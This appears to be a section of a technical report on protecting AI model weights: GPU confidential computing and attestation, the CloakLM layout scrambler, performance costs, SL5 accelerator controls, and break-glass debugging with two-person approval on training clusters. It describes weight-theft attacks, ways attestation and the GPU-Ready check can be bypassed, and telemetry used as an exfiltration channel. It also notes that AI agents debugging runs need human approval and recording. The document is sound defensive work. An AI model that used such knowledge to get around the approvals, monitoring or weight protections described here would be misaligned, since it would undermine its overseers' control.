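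2. The GPU starts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver in the guest then sets up an encrypted session with the GPU.
3. The guest asks the service for the key, and the service replies with a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.
4. The CPU and the GPU each sign a statement containing their measurements and this number. The CPU's statement also covers a public key that the guest has just created.
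5. The service checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the measurements with an approved list.
6. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weights' key with the guest's public key and sends it.

This check keeps the earlier protections in place across restarts. If the measurements include the boot parameters and the root hash of the read-only image, a guest that starts without lockdown or with a weaker SELinux policy produces different values and gets no key. The check doesn't detect an attacker who exploits a flaw after startup, because the measurements stay the same. Someone with a stolen attestation key, as in the TEE.fail attack, can also pass the check from an ordinary machine.

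The GPU also has its own check, which is easier to bypass. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), in full confidential mode the driver accepts no work until software in the guest sets a "GPU-Ready" bit. A user can set the bit by hand, and it is already set in NVIDIA's developer mode, although attestation fails in that mode. Operators should therefore rely on the key service's decision.

### From the encrypted file to the GPU

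A GPU outside the TEE cannot read the guest's private memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe two solutions. The one in general use relies on bounce buffers, areas of memory that the guest shares with the host:

1. The guest reads the encrypted weight file from a disk that the host controls.
2. The serving program decrypts the file in the guest's private memory.
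3. The GPU driver encrypts each portion again, with a key it shares with the GPU, and writes the ciphertext to a bounce buffer.
4. The GPU reads the buffer by DMA, decrypts the data and stores it in a protected region of HBM.
5. Hardware firewalls in the GPU prevent the CPU and other GPUs from reading that region.

The host can copy the bounce buffer but sees only ciphertext. The second encryption slows transfers because one CPU core does the work for each GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second in one test, and elsewhere give 3.5 GB per second with confidential mode and 51.6 without it. A GPU on the example node would need between 1.8 and 5 seconds to load its 17.5 GB share, instead of about a third of a second. The eight GPUs load in parallel, so together they could still keep up with disks that deliver 25 GB per second. The benchmark did not measure total start-up time.

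The other solution uses TDISP, a standard for bringing a PCIe device inside the TEE, so the GPU can reach private memory over an encrypted link without bounce buffers. The CPU and GPU must both support it, and any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic. Asad and Grunseid report that this support was not yet shipping on their system.

Confidential mode also blocks GPUDirect RDMA. This stops a network card from reading weights directly from HBM, but it also removes the fast path that nodes use to copy models to one another and exchange training data.

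### Root inside the protected machine

The TEE places the whole guest inside a single trust boundary. Root in the guest can attach to a worker with ptrace or load a kernel module, and an attacker who exploits the serving software with a malformed request gains access inside that boundary. The guest therefore needs the hardening that the host would otherwise need: kernel lockdown in confidentiality mode, ptrace_scope set to 3, a fixed set of BPF programs, a mandatory access control policy and a read-only image without a shell.

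The guest can be much smaller than a normal node's system, which makes this easier, but it still contains the GPU driver and any flaws in it. It also has to treat its virtual disk and network card as hostile, because the host supplies them. A compromised host could attack the guest through a flaw in its drivers for those devices.

### Is the copy in HBM encrypted?

Two papers from summer 2026 appear to disagree about whether confidential mode encrypts weights in GPU memory (HBM). Jain and colleagues write that the weights remain there as plaintext and that confidential mode only controls access to them. They cite *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent study. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. However, their list of what confidential mode encrypts includes PCIe copies, the channel for commands to the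 GPU and traffic between GPUs over NVLink, but not HBM. They also did not audit any security properties, so their introduction is weak evidence.

NVIDIA's documents differ by product:

| GPU | Memory in confidential mode | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | firewalls around a protected region, with no encryption of HBM mentioned | unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode |
| Blackwell (B200) | no encryption of HBM mentioned | encrypted when several GPUs serve one guest |
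| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | traffic to external video memory is encrypted | one GPU per guest |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | "protected", without details of how | inside a security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs |

The Rubin description comes from NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. Of the other three, NVIDIA's 2025 release notes mention memory encryption only for the RTX PRO 6000. Its memory chips sit on the circuit board, where someone could attach a probe. HBM is much harder to tap because it shares a package with the GPU chip, as NVIDIA describes for the H100. Jain and colleagues are therefore very probably right about Hopper and the B200, although the omission from the release notes does not prove it.

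The firewalls stop an attacker who is root on the host from reading the weights. An attacker who gets past the firewalls, for example through a flaw in the GPU's firmware or by probing the package, can read them.

### Scrambling the layout with CloakLM

CloakLM, the system that Jain and colleagues built, is meant for attackers who obtain this raw memory. It adds about 300 lines to PyTorch and vLLM and works in three ways:

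- It loads the model's layers in random order, so that their addresses no longer reveal the model's structure.
- It scatters the 2 MB pages that hold the weights across physical GPU memory, and can move them again while the service runs.
- It fills idle PCIe bandwidth with dummy traffic to slow anyone copying memory over the same link.

The serving program keeps using the same virtual addresses, so the model's output doesn't change.

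Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM against TunnelS, an attack that uses a modified GPU driver to copy another host's GPU memory. Without CloakLM, they rebuilt up to 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours by trying different orders for the contiguous pieces and checking the result against a known answer. With CloakLM, they could not rebuild even 64 MB in the same time. CloakLM's dummy traffic raised the time to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, but also added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte.

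The defence against Hermes, the PCIe recording attack, was tested only in emulation and on a small classifier. Scrambling the addresses cut the stolen copy's accuracy from about 0.9 to 0.5, no better than guessing.

These results cover attacks that depend on an orderly layout. The weights are still plaintext, and a GPU on the example node holds only about 8,300 pages of them. If the model were a lightly fine-tuned version of a public one, an attacker could probably recover the order by matching each page to the public model. Jain and colleagues describe their aim as making attacks harder, not keeping the weights secret.

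CloakLM does not defend against a compromised host operating system, hypervisor or firmware, which can look up where each page went. Running CloakLM inside a confidential guest would hide that information from the host, so the two defences could complement each other. The published tests did not include this combination.

### What confidential mode costs

Jain and colleagues put the latency cost of confidential computing at 10 to 20 per cent, citing papers from 2024 and 2025, and argue that this limits its use. Asad and Grunseid measured 1 to 3 per cent for well-configured serving on newer hardware. They used one server with eight B200 GPUs and ran each test twice, with the same disks and GPUs, changing only whether the confidential features were on. The results depended heavily on the software and the workload:

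| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, patched software | under 1% |
| One GPU, unmodified SGLang (a serving program) | 34 to 39% |
| One GPU, unmodified vLLM, eight requests at a time | 33% |
| Model of 229 billion parameters on four GPUs | 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| The same on eight GPUs, with short answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |

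Two mechanisms explain most of these figures. First, the CPU sends commands to the GPU over an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds to each job. vLLM sent about 185 jobs for each step of output, so it lost about 2.2 milliseconds on a step that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of jobs and launching it with one command. The second is a related delay in SGLang, where the GPU had to wait while each result was copied back to the CPU. Moving that copy to a separate thread removed almost all of the loss.

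The other mechanism is NVLink encryption, which reduces bandwidth by 10 to 18 per cent. Software cannot remove this overhead, but operators can reduce it by spreading a model over fewer GPUs. The example model's 140 GB would fit on a single B200, which has 183 GB of usable memory. Running it there would eliminate the NVLink overhead, but anyone who broke into that GPU would get the whole model instead of an eighth of it.

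The older range of 10 to 20 per cent therefore fits training and short answers. It is too high for long answers on a tuned system and too low for the unmodified serving software, which lost a third or more of its speed. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which probably benefits from low figures. NVIDIA, which also has an interest in low figures, reports minimal overhead from its own tests. The benchmark compared two kinds of virtual machine, so an operator who now runs Linux directly on the hardware would also lose some speed to virtualisation.

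### What the SL5 draft asks of the accelerator

In NVIDIA's design, the GPU accepts the guest as its trusted partner, so root in the guest can read the weights and a break in the CPU's TEE exposes the GPU as well. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues wants the accelerator to protect the weights without relying on the CPU at all. Three of its controls go beyond current products:

| Control | Requirement | Blackwell today |
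|---|---|---|
| SC-49 | the accelerator blocks the host from its memory, and no host privilege can override this | blocks the host, but relies on the CPU's TEE to do so |
| SC-8(1) | encrypted links between accelerators, and data that stays encrypted until it is inside one | encrypts NVLink, but the guest decrypts the weight file first |
| SI-7(15) | signature checks on all code the accelerator runs, and protection against harmful sequences of it | code checks rely on the CPU's TEE, with no check on sequences |

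Under SC-49 and SC-8(1), the weights would travel as ciphertext from storage to the accelerator. The accelerator would have to block the host's access to a region of accelerator memory before decrypting anything there. It would also have to finish encrypting a training checkpoint before letting the host read it. Root in the guest could not get the plaintext weights by reading main memory, which would hold them only as ciphertext.

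An attacker who controls the host could still choose which signed operations the accelerator runs, so SI-7(15) covers sequences as well as signatures. For example, one signed operation might copy weights to a working area, and another might return a working area to the host as output. A serving program may need both, but running one after the other would leak the model. Thiergart and colleagues suggest using larger fixed programs that the operator has checked in advance, and firmware that runs operations only in an approved order. They leave open whether enforcing an approved order is feasible for interpretability research, where the order changes with each experiment.

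The draft cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, as a promising approach. With this design, the operator doesn't have to trust the CPU. The chip isolates its own memory, and its firmware attests the sequence of tasks. The operator still has to trust the chip's firmware and its maker.

The draft also criticizes commercial products for excluding physical attacks from their threat models. Because weights must be in plaintext during computation, it calls for accelerators that detect tampering with the compute cores and memory, and suggests they might respond by erasing sensitive data. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a similar feature, a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, eighth in importance. Such features take years to develop, so the draft urges AI companies to approach chip makers while new designs are still at the architecture stage.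 The task force wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, but lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

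## How can engineers debug a training run on locked-down nodes?

The settings that stop an intruder from reading a worker's memory also block the tools engineers use to find out why a worker has hung. Workers hang or crash every day on large training runs, so operators need ways to diagnose faults without those tools. For the faults that remain, they need break-glass access, which is emergency access granted outside the normal rules for a short time, with a record of what happens.

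### How often large runs fail

Most training software keeps all the GPUs in step, so one failed GPU stops the whole run until the job restarts from a checkpoint. Meta's Llama 3 run of 2024 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), and hardware caused 78 per cent of them. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, give figures for a later Meta job and an estimate for a much larger cluster. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers the smaller cluster that trained the Solar Open model and counted 17 failures in 55 days. The rates below assume eight GPUs per server:

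| Run | GPUs | Failures per day | Failures per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open, 2025 | 504 | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3, 2024 | 16,384 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Later Meta job | about 32,000 | about 9 | 2.3 |
| Meta's estimate for a larger cluster | 100,000 | 80 | 6.4 |

The last row corresponds to one failure every 18 minutes. Scaling up the rate on 32,000 GPUs in proportion to the number of servers would give only 29 failures a day, so either failures grow faster than the number of servers or the estimate is too high. *MCCL* (2026) cites a calculation that, from network links alone, a cluster with 100,000 links would see its first failure in under half an hour if each link lasted five years on average.

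On Meta's later job, faults in HBM caused 23 per cent of interruptions and faulty PCIe devices caused 18 per cent. Automation could find and remove most of the servers responsible. Numerical errors, including silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error, were much harder to diagnose. Numerical errors caused 37 of the 678 interruptions, and engineers traced them to seven servers in investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports Google's estimate that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

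Other faults slow or halt a run without an alert. *Mycroft* (2025) describes jobs that stop and leave the GPUs idle until somebody notices. On the Solar Open cluster, operators identified slow nodes only after noticing that some sessions ran faster than others. With faults like these, an engineer's first instinct is to log in and look at the process.

### What a delay costs

Halting training for an hour loses 504 GPU-hours on the Solar Open cluster, 16,384 on the Llama 3 cluster and 100,000 on the largest one. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the loss on the largest cluster is $200,000.

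Suppose the run on 16,384 GPUs hangs and an engineer waits 15 minutes for a colleague to approve a login. If the whole run waits, this wastes 4,096 GPU-hours. If the operator replaces the suspect server with a spare and restarts the run, the wait idles only that server's eight GPUs, which wastes two GPU-hours. The operator therefore needs to find the faulty server quickly but can usually diagnose the fault later. Meta keeps a few GPUs on standby for such replacements, and the Solar Open cluster kept three spare nodes for every 60 in use.

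Automatic restarts also reduce the need for people to intervene. On the Solar Open cluster, median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours with manual recovery, a difference of about 700 GPU-hours. The sample is small, though, and only four of the 12 series of retries succeeded, which still leaves many faults for engineers to fix.

### Which setting removes which tool

py-spy, a widely used profiler, shows which function each thread of a Python program is running. It does this by reading the program's memory from outside:

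1. It finds the Python interpreter's main data structure in the target's memory.
2. It follows that structure to the list of threads.
3. For each thread, it reads the chain of function calls and prints the names and line numbers.

Reading a worker's call chain takes only a few kilobytes of data, but the kernel cannot grant permission for those kilobytes alone. A process that may read them may read the rest of the worker's memory. The profiler py-spy can also print each function's local variables, which could include a key or a user's prompt.

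| Tool | What engineers learn from it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| py-spy | where a Python program is stuck | ptrace_scope at 3, or no CAP_SYS_PTRACE |
| gdb and strace | the state of compiled code, and its system calls | the same |
| Core dumps | the memory of a crashed program | the dumpable flag at 0, or a core_pattern that discards dumps |
| perf | where the CPU spends its time | a strict perf_event_paranoid, or a container's seccomp filter |
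| eBPF profilers | activity across the node, such as stalled network transfers | a fixed set of signed BPF programs, and in part confidentiality mode |
| CUDA-GDB | the state of a stopped GPU program | ptrace_scope at 3 |
| GPU core dumps | GPU memory after an error | leaving them off, or the GPU's confidential mode |

Containers block several of these tools by default. Docker has blocked perf's system call since version 17.06, according to Goldfuss's *Enabling `perf` in Kubernetes with Docker's default seccomp profile*. *why strace doesnt work in docker* (2020) traces the rule for ptrace tools to the container software's source code, which lets a container call process_vm_readv if it has CAP_SYS_PTRACE.

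Adding that capability after a run hangs doesn't help, because Kubernetes replaces a pod when its definition changes, which kills the hung process. This gives engineers a reason to leave the capability on permanently. Ray is a framework that runs Python programs across many machines, and its guide *Profiling with py-spy* adds the capability to every pod in the cluster. The guide warns that Kubernetes' two stricter security standards forbid this. Engineers can instead add a temporary debug container to a running pod, but the same standards apply to it.

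*Profile Python applications on SUNK*, a guide from the GPU rental company CoreWeave, adds the CAP_SYS_PTRACE capability and then runs a privileged container on every node to set ptrace_scope to 0 and perf_event_paranoid to -1. The guide warns against leaving that container running in production, but these are settings of the node's kernel, so they persist after the container is removed, until someone resets them or restarts the node. Lowering ptrace_scope also seems unnecessary for py-spy, because a debug container with CAP_SYS_PTRACE passes the check at levels 1 and 2.

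### A break-glass procedure

A safer procedure opens one node for one person:

1. Automation removes the suspect node from the run, and a spare takes its place.
2. An engineer requests access, naming the node, the fault, the tools and the time needed.
3. A second person who understands the fault approves or refuses.
4. The access system issues a credential that works only on that node and expires within, say, an hour.
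5. The operator revokes the node's own credentials for checkpoint storage and the key service, so that the session can't reach more than the node already holds. If the fault doesn't depend on the running process, the operator also stops the workers and restarts the node without the weights.
6. The engineer connects through a gateway that records the session on another machine, where root on the node can't alter the recording.
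7. The gateway ends the session at the deadline. An expired credential prevents new logins but usually leaves open connections alone.
8. The operator reinstalls the node from the signed image, and it rejoins only after passing attestation.

Opening one node of a very large run exposes little of the model. Two trillion parameters at 16 bits take up 4 TB, so if 512 servers share them evenly, each holds about 8 GB. The example node is a worse case because it holds all 140 GB of its model.

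Step 5 conflicts with the most useful kind of debugging, which is inspecting the hung process while the weights are still in HBM. The recording captures the commands and their output, but not what a program did with the memory it read. Blocking the node's outbound traffic, except through the gateway, partly makes up for this.

Several of the strongest settings, such as ptrace_scope at 3, cannot be relaxed without a restart, which erases the hung process, so the operator has to choose the settings in advance. With ptrace_scope at 2, an approved session with CAP_SYS_PTRACE can attach to a hung worker, but so can an intruder who gains full root. At 3, engineers rely on what the program recorded about itself, and break-glass access means restarting the node into a debugging image. If the key service checks attestation, it will not release the weights' key to that image.

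### Two-person control at AI laboratories and in the SL5 draft

Control AC-3(2) in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires dual authorization, meaning two people must approve a sensitive action before it can happen. Each organisation chooses which actions this covers, with emphasis on those involving its most valuable models or the keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two approvers must hold the highest of five clearance levels, which involves checked interviews with the person and their references, followed by intensive monitoring. The underlying NIST control suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

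The draft accepts two ways to enforce this:

- An approval workflow is software that refuses to act until both people agree. Anyone who administers the software may be able to bypass it.
- With split knowledge, each person holds part of a secret. In the simplest version, the operator creates a random value A as long as the key K and calculates B = K ⊕ A. One person keeps A and the other keeps B. Neither part alone reveals anything about K, but A ⊕ B gives it back.

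Split knowledge also protects against a dishonest administrator of the workflow software. But the complete key exists wherever the two parts are combined, so the operator should combine them in a key service or TEE, not on the node that needs debugging.

The draft bans interactive coding inside Weight Enclaves, which makes break-glass access harder there. The control doesn't mention debuggers, but a debugging session closely resembles interactive coding. An operator would probably have to send in a signed diagnostic program and take out its report. The enclave's bandwidth limit would let a short report through quickly but hold back a memory dump.

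AI laboratories publish the principle of two-person control but few details:

- Anthropic's *frontier model security* recommends that nobody have permanent access to critical environments, and that staff ask a coworker for time-limited access with a business reason.
- Anthropic's *activating asl3 protections* lists two-party authorization for access to weights among more than 100 controls.
- OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval, multi-factor authentication and detailed logging for unreleased weights.
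- Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes an internal OpenAI system, AccessManager, that gives researchers only the access they need and for a limited time.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has cut the number of both human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. Automated accounts matter because AI agents now do much of the engineering work. An agent that investigates a failed run needs the same approval and recording as a person, and the approver should not be another agent controlled by the same engineer.

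Cloud providers have a related control for their own staff. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox and Google Cloud's Access Approval let customers approve or reject a support engineer's access to customer data, but they don't cover the customer's own engineers.

### Ways to need emergency access less often

A process may always read its own memory, so a training program can report on itself even with ptrace_scope at 3. Python's standard faulthandler module can print every thread's call chain on a signal or after a timeout. The output includes functions and line numbers, much as py-spy's does, but no variables. A flight recorder keeps a running list of recent events in memory and saves it when something fails. PyTorch includes one for collective operations, in which a whole group of GPUs exchanges data.

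Meta built a diagnostic tool on similar data. Salpekar and colleagues explain how it finds the server behind a hang:

1. Every 5 to 20 seconds, the tool collects records of collective operations from all the GPUs.
2. If the run hangs, it works out which operations are waiting for others, and follows the chain to the one that blocks the rest.
3. Within that operation, it finds the GPU that never joined, or that joined and made no progress.

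If the run is only slow, the tool looks for the GPUs that spend the least time in collective operations, because these arrive last and all the others wait for them. An analysis takes under five seconds even with 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 hangs in jobs with hundreds of GPUs, and the tool identified the right server in 97.8 per cent of them. The result is less certain for natural faults on a full cluster.

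These records describe timing and progress, so most engineers can see them without access to the weights. On the Solar Open cluster, five organisations used a shared monitoring system to diagnose a storage bottleneck together.

However, telemetry can also carry data out of the node. Meta's tool uses less than 1 MB per GPU. A compromised worker that sent 1 MB of weights every five seconds would leak its 17.5 GB share in about a day. Fixed fields and strict size limits make this much harder.

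Engineers can reproduce some faults without the real model. To find servers that corrupt data, Meta runs the same training steps several times on a single machine, with settings that should give identical results, and compares the checkpoints. A mismatch points to faulty hardware. The test only compares the checkpoints with each other, so random weights should work as well as real ones. *LLM-PRISM* notes that demanding training work can expose defects that factory tests miss, so the test still has to load the GPU heavily.

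Dummy weights cannot reproduce an error that depends on the real values. To investigate such an error, the operator can run a signed script on the node that reports only summaries, such as the largest parameter in each layer. This report would probably have revealed the jump in 32 parameters without showing anyone the weights.

A separate debug pool gives engineers machines with every tool enabled and no valuable model. It suits software bugs, but a small pool misses problems that appear only at scale. The Solar Open storage bottleneck appeared with 60 nodes but not in tests with two to four.

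Operators can also make each failure less urgent by splitting a run into groups of thousands of GPUs, each training a full copy of the model, as Salpekar and colleagues did. When a server fails, only its group restarts while the others continue. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to three, which would raise the share of time spent training from 44 to 80 per cent.

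### Slower research or a routine exception

Researchers reasonably complain that strict controls slow them down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that securing the company's research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that many workloads stayed paused until the company had moved them. Those measures mainly contain AI agents and were much broader than limits on debugging, so the delays are only indirect evidence that debugging limits slow research. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes prototype isolated environments built to test how much they reduce productivity, but gives no figure.

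The opposite danger is that engineers use emergency access so often that approval becomes a formality. Demand can be roughly estimated from Meta's failure data, whose 678 interruptions cover some 74 days of training at about nine a day. The numerical errors came from seven servers, so engineers would have needed emergency access for them about once every ten days. If they also logged in for each of the 109 communication timeouts and software bugs, the total would be about 1.6 sessions a day. At the same proportions, a larger cluster with 80 failures a day would have about 14 sessions a day, and few approvers would examine each one carefully.

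None of these laboratories' documents reports how often staff use or misuse emergency access. In a related incident, an unintended route stayed open for several weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used Anthropic models outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights.

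Operators can detect leftover access sooner by automatically comparing open sessions, added capabilities and kernel settings with the list of current approvals. More broadly, Anthropic plans to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027, with AI checking them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. Operators can also count break-glass sessions by cause, since recurring causes show which diagnostics they should build into the training program.
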